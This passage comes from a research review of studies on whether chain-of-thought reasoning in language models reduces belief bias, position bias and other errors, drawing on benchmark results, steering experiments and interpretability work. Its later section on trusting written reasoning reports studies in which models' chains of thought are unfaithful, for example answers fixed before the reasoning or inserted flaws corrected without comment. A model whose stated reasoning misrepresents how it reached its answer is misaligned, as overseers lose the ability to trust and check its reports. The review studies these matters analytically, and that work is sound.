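Even then the two would be hard to separate completely, because reinforcement learning mostly rewards answers that follow a chain of thought. A model may learn to reason well in writing while its immediate answers stay poor. For example, *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports that on a Chinese-language character-counting test, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99.2% of the time after reasoning but only 55.8% when it answered directly. For QwQ-32B, the figures were 92.6% and 36.8%.

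A model can also give good immediate answers without reasoning training. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), ChatGPT models solved the great majority of problems like the bat-and-ball problem, even when told to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation. So a strong result with thinking switched off isn't necessarily due to reasoning training.

### BIS Reasoning and effort settings

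*BIS Reasoning 1.0*, the Japanese test of 5,000 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, reports results for two models at two settings each. It also reports the models' results on belief-violating syllogisms from an older test, NeuBAROCO. Judging by the percentages, there were 334 of these.

| Model and setting | BIS Reasoning | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 99.7% | 91.9% |
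| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum effort | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 61.1% |

GPT-5-nano made 58 errors on BIS Reasoning at medium effort and 1,539 at minimum effort. Its training was the same both times, so the difference must come from how much it reasoned. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, made more errors when thinking (44) than when not (21). Taken at face value, this result means that the model's answers were already reliable without thinking, perhaps because of its training.

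But Qwen3-32B may have reasoned even with thinking mode off, because the prompt neither required nor prohibited an explanation. When Bertolazzi and colleagues allowed it only a one-word verdict, it wrongly rejected about one in ten valid syllogisms with implausible conclusions. BIS Reasoning may also use easier forms of argument. On NeuBAROCO, Qwen3-32B did get 12 more items right with thinking.

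A bigger problem is that every correct answer on BIS Reasoning is "yes". A model that said yes to everything would score 100%, so a high score can't show that a model reasons well. Claude 3 Opus may have scored low because it judged the conclusions by whether they were true, or because it rejects arguments of all kinds too readily. GPT-5-nano might likewise be more likely to say no at minimum effort, whatever the topic. Calculating a CE would also require believable conclusions and invalid arguments.

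The researchers also took 100 syllogisms that GPT-4o had got wrong and retried them with five different prompts. GPT-4o got 87 right when prompted to reason step by step but only 5 when given the original prompt again, so luck on the second attempt explains little of the gain. It also got 65 right with a more polite version of the question that didn't ask for reasoning, so the chain of thought doesn't seem to be the only possible explanation for the gain. Politeness may have led GPT-4o to write a longer reply or made it more inclined to say yes. Either would raise the score on a test where yes is always right.

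### Reinforcement learning and counterfactual problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, came closer to testing the effect of training itself. They trained two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite some of the test problems so that each stated a false rule. For example, the usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to factor it as 2² × 3, add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. In a rewritten problem, the rule is to add the results instead, which gives 3 + 2 = 5.

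| Trained model | Ordinary problems | Counterfactual problems | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 64.2% | 36.0% | 28.2 |
| 7B | 74.8% | 41.2% | 33.6 |

On the divisor problem, the model applied the usual rule and answered 6. It made the same kind of error when a problem redefined average speed as time divided by distance. Both are clear cases of recitation, though Chen and colleagues don't count how many errors were of this kind.

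These drops show that the trained models still recite, but not whether training made them recite more or less. Finding out would require running the original Qwen2.5 models on the same counterfactual problems, and Chen and colleagues report no such test. If the untrained 7B model scored 35%, for example, training would have helped with false rules as well as true ones, whereas a score of 45% would mean that training had made the model worse at following false rules.

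Some of the drop may also come from bad problems. Three doctoral students checked a sample of 50 problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. That leaves too few bad problems to explain a 30-point drop, but the students didn't check the answer key.

Chen and colleagues did include the untrained models in another experiment. They trained each model on 2,000 problems about similar topics, then measured its gain on other problems, grouped by how different they were from the training set. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The 3B model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. Each group had only 80 problems, so losses this small could be due to chance, but in both models the gain shrank steadily as the problems became less like the training set. This gives some reason to doubt that training on mathematics carries over to very different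 tasks.

The training was light compared with that of o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens during training, and accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by only about 2 points for the 3B model and 5 for the 7B. The results therefore provide little evidence about larger reasoning-trained models.

### Counting fruit with distractions

Some of the best evidence that longer thinking can hurt comes from tasks that researchers built to test this. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses "inverse scaling" to mean that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. In one of its tasks, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two. A second version replaces the riddle with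 Python code.

The experiments varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, models were asked for different amounts of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens. In the natural version, models decided how long to reason, and their five answers to each question were ranked by reasoning length. Each task had 2,500 questions, each with one to five distracting statements.

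| Model | Riddle, controlled | Riddle, natural | Code, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall | Nearly 100% to about 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No comparable fall | 70% to 30% with five distractions | Little change |
| o3 | Stable | Slight fall | Improved |

The controlled results for Claude Opus 4 are the most convincing because the researchers set the amount of reasoning. R1's much larger fall is harder to interpret. It appeared only when the model chose how long to reason, and the model may have reasoned longer because it had already made a mistake.

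The chains of thought suggest how longer thinking can hurt. Models focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer partway through and then went back to the details. OpenAI's models were less affected by the distractions but tended to apply a remembered solution when the question looked like a famous problem. Altered puzzles cause the same failure.

Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced accuracy on two other kinds of task. When models had to predict a student's grades from several facts, more reasoning led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant facts, though giving them worked examples largely corrected this. All the models also became less accurate with longer reasoning on logic puzzles where they had to work out who likes what and who sits where from a long list of clues. But on several standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the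 models reasoned. Longer reasoning does hurt accuracy on some tasks, but these experiments can't show how common the harm is because the tasks were designed to produce it.

### Why long reasoning and wrong answers go together

Other studies compare the long and short chains of thought that a model happens to write. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Marjanović and colleagues, which found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a "sweet spot" in length and that the model tended to return to ideas it had already explored. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes several studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point, then falls.

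One explanation for why longer thinking can hurt is that every step risks a mistake. The model needs the early steps to reach the answer, but later ones may add more risk than they remove. Research cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* supports this explanation and finds that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable.

But harder questions also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. The strength of the relationship between length and errors varies too. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that length and "overthinking", a label for excessive deliberation, each separately predicted biased answers from Qwen3 models. Chains of thought with that label averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), the correlation between length and correctness on tests of social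 stereotypes was only −0.15 to −0.23, which would mean that length accounts for about 2% to 5% of the variation in correctness.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found the opposite relationship when it asked models for estimates that their own values might influence. With Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine questions. But most models also wrote more when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that the study labels "bad". Since the first estimate affected the length, the correlation can't show that longer reasoning reduced the bias.

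*The First Impression Problem* reports something similar for reasoning models in general. Models wrote longer chains of thought when their direct answer was further from the one they reached by reasoning. For R1 on the character-counting test, the difference was 32%. A long chain of thought may therefore be a sign that the model's first guess conflicts with its reasoning, much as people take longer over syllogisms in which logic conflicts with belief.

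### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, such as first in a list. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) tested for it on multiple-choice questions, using 13 combinations of model and question set. The models were DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it and two ordinary models prompted to reason. In 12 of the 13 combinations, questions with longer chains of thought showed more position bias, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.41 after adjusting for accuracy.

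The adjustment reduces the concern about difficult questions but may not remove it, so the researchers also ran an intervention in which they cut off a chain of thought at different points and had the model continue from there. The later the cut, the more often the model switched to an option in its preferred position. For a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the rate rose from 16% to 32%.

The researchers regard this as evidence that length causes the bias. It is better evidence than a correlation, but they appear to have grouped the cuts by the number of tokens already written. Only long chains of thought can be cut late, so the late group probably contains more hard questions. Comparing early and late cuts within the same chain of thought would avoid this problem.

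The full-size R1 had a very small overall position bias of 0.019, which rose to 0.071 for the longest quarter of its reasoning. A model that can identify the correct answer will usually choose it wherever it appears, so position can have little effect.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices, with and without a prompt to explain their reasoning first. Position bias became stronger in all four when they explained their reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen3 8B it reversed from 0.31 to −1.14. The reversal is hard to explain as a justification of the model's first preference. Writing out the reasoning seems instead to have replaced one position bias with another.

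However, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were less affected by position when the answer to a question was in one of several documents. This may be because a model searching through documents can use its chain of thought to find and restate the relevant passage, whereas further reasoning may not reveal a better choice between options the model considers about equally good.

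### Decision biases at different thinking budgets

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) directly tested whether more thinking reduces the biases that dual-process theory attributes to intuition. It collected 12,350 model responses to 30 business decisions covering six biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Each decision had two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and the score was how far the model's average answer moved between them, as a fraction of the scale.

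Thinking did not reduce the movement. GPT-5.1 moved by 0.24 with thinking off and 0.30 with it on. Across four model families, the reasoning versions moved 0.031 more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. This interval is consistent with no effect or a small increase in bias, and it makes the substantial decrease that the theory would predict unlikely.

The experiment provides less evidence about long thinking, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 stayed well below their limits. Kraishan allowed up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 every time. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model often exceeded the lowest limit. Reporting only the limits would have made the experiment look like a test of an eightfold increase in thinking.

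Anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. On four of the other biases, their answers tended to shift the opposite way, as if the models were overcorrecting. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five problems that tested it, while extra thinking did not. With only five problems, this could be chance (p = 0.057). If the result holds up, the content of what a model writes before answering may matter more than its length.

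### Other people's beliefs

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. The hardest test, HiToM, has questions about where one character thinks another thinks an object is, with up to four layers of belief. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

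| Models | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt somewhat on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. Higher reasoning effort also seemed to lower o3's accuracy on HiToM, which fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged thinking makes models worse at complex social reasoning.

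An output limit could explain much of this. Gong and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is very short for a reasoning-trained model. R1's incorrect responses on HiToM cluster at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or about 2,048 tokens of English. If the limit included the chain of thought, many of these responses may be unfinished.

Their other results fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, better than it did with unrestricted thinking or none. Stopping early would leave room for an answer. Removing the multiple-choice options raised R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1%. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower score to R1 matching options instead of reasoning, but a HiToM question can have 15 options, and checking each one also uses tokens.

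Repeating the test with a higher limit would settle whether the limit caused the losses. Until then, the large losses on HiToM are weak evidence that thinking harms social reasoning. The losses on ToMATO are smaller but harder to attribute to the limit, since the chains of thought there were less concentrated near it.

### Doubts that don't change the answer

A longer chain of thought can contain the right objection without changing the conclusion. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. One source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, for example a margin of error about fifty times too narrow for the number of customers studied.

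Claude Opus 4.5 identified the error every time it was shown that claim by itself and asked to review the statistics. In the group conversation, it questioned the statistic in only 15% of its chains of thought, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those. Across the six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

Telling models to think carefully and evaluate all the sources critically made no meaningful difference. Telling them to check whether the numbers were consistent reduced some models' trust in the impossible statistics, but also in valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made the models properly selective. Opus 4.5 seems to be a partial exception. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, its reliance on the source fell by 0.24 with impossible statistics and 0.05 with valid ones.

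Pradhan and Goley's study shows that a doubt can appear in a chain of thought and still be left out of the final judgement, as happened with the altered puzzles and medical cases. They didn't compare the same models with thinking on and off, so the study can't show that thinking made the results worse.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) took pairs of cases that should get the same decision and measured how far a model's predictions for the two diverged over its chain of thought. In all nine combinations of model and data, thinking made the model more confident in whichever answer it was already moving towards. This could remove a difference between the two predictions if both were moving towards the same answer, but it turned a small difference into a confident disagreement if biased reasoning moved them towards opposite answers.

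Thinking can also bias a model's search for evidence, much as people sometimes use deliberation to defend a first answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which thinking brought up a strong prior belief and the model then searched for confirmation of it. Without thinking, the same model searched neutrally and found the answer.

### Tasks on which thinking also hurts people

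Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used psychology to predict where a chain of thought would hurt models' performance. They tested models on versions of six tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate or explain things in words.

In one task, the solver sees 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and has to judge whether a new string follows the same rules. People often learn to recognize the pattern without being able to describe it, and trying to put it into words can make them less accurate. The version for models had 4,400 problems, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

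| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | −23.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | −8.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | −8.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | +1.8 |

o1-preview scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on the same sample without a chain of thought. That 36-point gap is the study's largest, but it compares two different models. GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence about thinking, because only the prompt changed.

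A chain of thought also hurt performance on two other tasks. All six models that could handle images became worse at recognizing a face they had seen among others that fit the same description. To learn a pattern with exceptions, models needed up to 331% more rounds of practice, presumably because they kept looking for a simple rule.

On the remaining three tasks, thinking did not consistently hurt models, even though it hurts people. Models generally got better at recognising contradictory statements, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' familiarity with formal logic. They also got better at combining many facts to make a choice, a task on which people run out of working memory. Thinking made little difference on a question about tilting glasses of water. People do better on that task by imagining the movement than by describing it, and a language model probably can't do either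 the way a person does.

### When thinking helps

Thinking helps most when a model can reach the answer through steps it can write down and check, and when its immediate answers leave room for improvement. Syllogisms meet the first condition, because the premises contain all the information needed and a short procedure shows whether the conclusion follows. Tasks that involve hidden letter patterns or faces don't, because much of the information is lost when the model puts it into words.

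Reasoning can only help if a model has room to improve, which explains some results that otherwise look contradictory. Reasoning raised R1's score on counting characters by 43 points. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B on other simple tasks involving letters. On four of them, thinking made almost no difference because the model was already close to perfect without it. Qwen3.6-27B did slightly worse with thinking when it was given one worked example.

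Being able to check each step isn't enough if the model is working on the wrong problem. Counting an apple and an orange is easy to check, but the riddle includes something else to calculate. Similarly, the familiar wording of an altered puzzle suggests a different question with a known solution. In both cases, a model can reason correctly for a long time without getting closer to the answer. *BrainBench* found that extended thinking helped when the first reading of a question was too literal but could hurt when the first intuition was right.

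When a judgement has no checkable answer, as with business estimates and decisions about people, there is no point at which the reasoning clearly fails. A wrong step in a proof may lead to a contradiction that makes the model go back. A biased reason for rejecting a job applicant produces no such contradiction, so the model can keep building on it.

Reinforcement learning may widen this difference, because ordinary mathematics problems seldom include irrelevant riddles or small changes to famous questions. A model trained on ordinary problems gets much more practice at carrying out a solution than at deciding whether that solution fits the question.

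## Is the bias removed inside the model or overridden on the way to the answer?

The bias is probably overridden, though the evidence is indirect. When a model writes a chain of thought, the believability of a syllogism's conclusion has much less effect on its verdict, but its internal representations of "valid" and "true" stay about as similar as they are without one. Researchers have compared these representations only just before the answer, so they could have missed changes earlier in the reasoning.

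Whether the bias is removed or overridden matters most on hard problems. If reasoning only overrides it, the bias could return whenever the reasoning is weak or stops too early.

### Directions for "valid" and "true"

Each layer of a language model represents each token of text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A yes-or-no concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely to answer "yes".

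Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for such directions in the ten models they had tested for belief bias:

1. They gave a model syllogisms and recorded the activation at the last token before its verdict, at every layer.
2. They averaged the activations for arguments the model called valid, and separately for those it called invalid. They used the model's own verdicts, right or wrong, because they wanted to know what the model treats as valid.
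3. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gave a validity direction.
4. They did the same with single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model judged true or false. This gave a plausibility direction.
5. They measured how closely the two directions agree by their cosine similarity.

For two directions *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

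Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, or an angle of about 50 to 61 degrees. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues found directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category contains another. These directions had similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13.

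The control concepts show that the overlap doesn't arise for every yes-or-no question. But calling an argument valid and calling a statement true both express approval, so the two directions might both reflect a general notion of "correct" that has little to do with belief. Comparing validity with whether a sum is right would help test this.

### Changing one judgement with the other direction

To test whether the validity direction influences the model's judgement or only reflects it, Bertolazzi and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it works. They added the direction when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every verdict when applied in late layers and almost none in early layers.

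They then swapped the directions, using the plausibility direction to steer judgments of validity and the validity direction to steer judgments of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts on at least one of the tasks when applied at the most effective layer. In Qwen3-4B, the figure was about half. Pushing a model towards "true" can therefore make it call an argument valid, and pushing it towards "valid" can make it call a statement true.

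This explains how belief could affect a verdict on a syllogism, but it doesn't show that a believable conclusion normally does so. The researchers added the full difference between "true" and "false", which may be a much larger change than an ordinary conclusion produces.

### What a chain of thought leaves in place

If a chain of thought worked by separating the two concepts, their directions should be less similar after it. Across the ten models, Bertolazzi and colleagues found no significant difference in the directions' similarity with and without a chain of thought (p = 0.625), although the content-effect score (CE) fell substantially with one. The plausibility direction could still reverse verdicts after a chain of thought.

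A regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt separates the two influences on CE. With similarity *s*, it predicts

CE = −0.260 + 0.557*s* + 0.188 (if the model answers directly)

At a similarity of 0.55, the predicted content effect (CE) is 0.23 for direct answers and 0.05 after a chain of thought. The predicted CE also rises with similarity, but only by 0.09 between similarities of 0.48 and 0.64, about half the difference that writing out the reasoning makes.

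This is what one would expect from an override. Belief would influence the answer as much as before, but written reasoning would strengthen the influence of logic enough to outweigh it, much as in the signal-detection example for people. Plots of the activations fit this account. Many points lie near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model doesn't use a chain of thought, but they form tighter groups further from it when the model does.

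There are three reasons why this falls short of proof:

- **Timing.** By the last token before the answer, a model that has reasoned in writing has usually already stated its conclusion. The activation may mostly record that conclusion, whatever produced it. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest following both concepts through the whole chain.
- **What similarity measures.** The two directions come from separate tasks. The angle between them doesn't show how much the believability of a conclusion affects the model while it judges a syllogism. Reasoning could remove that effect and leave the angle unchanged.
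- **The statistical test.** A high p-value doesn't show that there is no difference. The test also treated the two sets of results as separate groups, though they came from the same models, so it could have missed a small, consistent change.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026), a study of gender stereotypes, has a similar problem with interpretation. It tested five models on questions to which the correct answer was always that there wasn't enough information. A chain of thought made some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, treat stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words more equally. A small classifier could still usually predict from the activations whether the model would give a stereotypical answer, so Pearman and colleagues conclude that the bias remained inside the model. But the classifier was predicting the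 model's own answer, so its success shows that the activations contain that answer, which would also be true of an unbiased model.

### Steering the bias away

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to reduce belief bias without written reasoning. They averaged a model's activations over the syllogisms, subtracted the average over the true-or-false statements, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. This should shift the model toward judging validity rather than truth.

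At layer 43 of the 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, the intervention lowered CE from 0.348 to 0.072, slightly below the level the model reached with a chain of thought. Accuracy on congruent and incongruent items, worked out from the published figures, shows that the two methods had different effects:

| Qwen2.5-32B | Congruent items | Incongruent items | Average | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 99.0% | 64.2% | 81.6% | 0.348 |
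| Direct answer with steering | 85.8% | 78.6% | 82.2% | 0.072 |
| Chain of thought | 99.3% | 89.9% | 94.6% | 0.095 |

Steering gained about 14 points on items where belief and logic disagree (incongruent items) and lost about 13 on items where they agree (congruent items). The model stopped using plausibility as a guide but didn't get much better at logic. The chain of thought corrected most of the errors on incongruent items without lowering accuracy on congruent ones. This is further evidence that the chain of thought works by strengthening the model's use of logic, since merely weakening the influence of belief should have caused some errors on congruent items.

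For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports that steering lowered CE from 0.213 to 0.043 and raised accuracy from 86.54% to 96.70%. That would be a real improvement in logic, but the paper's main table lists the same 96.70% for this model with a chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error. The researchers chose which layer to steer based on the results, apparently on the same syllogisms, which probably makes both models' figures look slightly better than they should.

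In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) steered eight small models that had no reasoning training, using a direction built from the difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect verdicts. Fixed steering helped most of the models, but not Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B when they answered without worked examples. Steering Llama one way raised its accuracy on valid arguments, and steering it the other way raised its accuracy on invalid ones, much as if steering only moved the threshold for answering "valid".

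They therefore made the push depend on the argument. Their method compares the model's activation with stored activations from syllogisms whose validity is known. It pushes one way if most of the closest matches are valid and the other way otherwise. This raised Llama's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. Half of their measure compares valid with invalid arguments, as the competition's measure did, so these figures aren't comparable with CE.

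The result suggests that the model's activations contained better information about validity than its answers did. But the stored examples used the same logical forms as the test, so the lookup may have matched familiar forms and supplied the verdict itself. Fixed steering only partly carried over to other reasoning tasks. On one deduction test, it raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by about 3 points and lowered Gemma 2 9B's by 10.

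### A circuit for simple syllogisms

Steering shows that belief and logic can both influence a model's verdict, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for those parts in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct answer is C, but copying what followed "A are" the first time would give B.

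Kim and colleagues found that the model does this in stages. Early layers favour B, in effect reciting the first premise. Some attention heads detect that B appears twice, and one of them suppresses it. Later heads copy C to the end of the sentence. So even a small model that writes no reasoning can correct a recited answer as it processes the prompt.

To test whether these heads were responsible, they replaced the output of selected heads with its average. When the arguments used letters, disabling the circuit lowered performance, and the circuit alone was enough to restore it. When the arguments used words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only if the premises were true, such as "all men are humans", and not if they were false, such as "all people are blond".

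They then changed only the subject of the argument, which doesn't affect whether C or B is the right ending. This made almost no difference on average when the arguments used letters, but with words it considerably weakened the model's preference for the right ending, though the size of the effect varied a lot. They attribute this to other heads, which bring in knowledge about the subject and interfere with the circuit.

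On this account, the model has a general way of handling the argument, and belief interferes from outside it. A stronger logical signal could therefore determine the answer even if the interference remained. But GPT-2 Medium got only 67% of these arguments right, and the study included no reasoning-trained models. The researchers found similar suppression in several larger models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but the contributions of individual heads were harder to separate in those models.

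### A first guess that keeps coming back

The clearest evidence that a first guess can persist through a chain of thought comes from other tasks. *The First Impression Problem* calls a model's immediate guess its "internal bias". The researchers estimated this bias by having the model answer 64 times without reasoning, then compared those answers with the one it gave after reasoning. As noted earlier, chains of thought tended to be longer when the two conflicted. This held for three models on tests of letter counting, logic and mathematics, with differences in length of 21% to 43%.

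The models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether or not it matched their guess. The extra length came afterwards, as they kept rechecking that answer, which suggests that the pattern isn't simply due to harder questions.

Two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation tested for cause. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had worked out an answer, so it had to decide from its own reasoning whether to continue. This cut the remaining text by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. In the second, they changed the guess itself by training the model on short statements of a right or wrong answer:

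| Statements used in training | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Wrong answer to the test question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Correct answers to other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Correct answer to the test question | 412.1 | 76.6% |

The first two rows use questions where the model's guess had been close to its reasoned answer, and the last two use questions where the guess had been far from it. Planting a wrong answer made the reasoning longer and less accurate, while planting a correct one made it shorter and more accurate. The guess therefore affects the reasoning, even though the model usually still reaches the right answer.

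The researchers also measured the model's attention to different parts of the text. When it was about to reconsider an answer, its attention to the question rose to more than four times the usual level. They suggest that looking back at the question revives the first guess. Chains of thought were longer when the first guess was far from the reasoned answer, and several existing methods for shortening chains left this effect largely intact. On letter counting, such chains were still 27% to 46% longer with these methods, compared with 32% without them.

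This is close to what an override would look like. The guess remains active and conflicts with the worked answer, but the model usually gives the worked answer. None of the syllogism studies described here ran such an experiment, so it is speculation that the same happens with believable conclusions.

### Decisions made before the reasoning

Some chains of thought may have nothing to override, because the model's final answer is fixed before it starts writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations at different points in the chain. On general-knowledge questions, the classifier could often predict the answer near the start, well before another model could predict it from the text. On difficult science questions, its accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning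 went on.

Stopping the models once the classifier was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, at similar accuracy. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the predicted answer shifted a lot, so they seem to reflect real uncertainty, at least at the level of whole responses.

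Syllogisms could involve both patterns. Qwen3-14B was already nearly perfect on congruent items without reasoning, so a chain of thought could correct few verdicts there. But reasoning greatly improved its accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, so many of those verdicts changed.

A model can also use its reasoning to defend a choice it has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would use a tool, such as a search function, to answer a request. A simple classifier predicted the choice very reliably from the models' activations before the first word of reasoning. This alone is weak evidence of an early decision, because the request and the list of tools often make the right choice obvious.

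Their steering experiment is more informative. They steered the models towards or away from using a tool, and at the strongest settings this reversed between 11% and 79% of choices. Steering in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool only changed the volume, then that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

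Under the strongest push, Qwen3-4B changed its choice more often with thinking on than with it off (62% of the time versus 29% in one test). However, Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that an early decision by itself controls what follows.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

An easier approach would be to read the chain of thought and see whether the model sets its belief aside, but this works only if the text describes what produced the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested this in twelve open reasoning-trained models on 7,186 problems. They inserted flawed reasoning at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

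They count a model as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions. Its normal response must be consistent from reasoning to answer. Its response after the insertion must also be consistent, and if it changes course, it must openly identify the flaw. Finally, the insertion must change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. On logical reasoning, the models were faithful 58% of the time on average, from 89% for Qwen3-32B to 9% for GPT-OSS-120B.

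Most of the failures behind the 49.7% figure came from inconsistency after the insertion, for example when a model dropped the flawed argument without comment and gave the right answer. Inconsistency in normal responses was comparatively rare, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all ordinary chains of thought are misleading. The definition also penalizes a model that openly rejects the flaw and keeps its original answer, because the answer hasn't changed. That seems wrong for a measure of faithfulness, since a reliable reasoner should reject a bad argument.

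Even so, the silent corrections show that something other than the preceding text can determine an answer. A chain of thought that includes "the conclusion is false, but it follows" is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Reinforcement learning may make chains of thought less faithful. Adding it after training on worked examples lowered the share of faithful outputs from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct final answers do little to keep a model's reasoning consistent with its answer.

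### Override and rationalization in people

Psychologists distinguish similar possibilities in people. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes a 2015 account by Pennycook and colleagues in which several intuitive answers come to mind at different speeds, and the person may or may not notice that the answers conflict. Deliberation can then lead the person to set aside the first answer or to find a justification for it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) adds that people often sense a conflict even when they give the intuitive answer.

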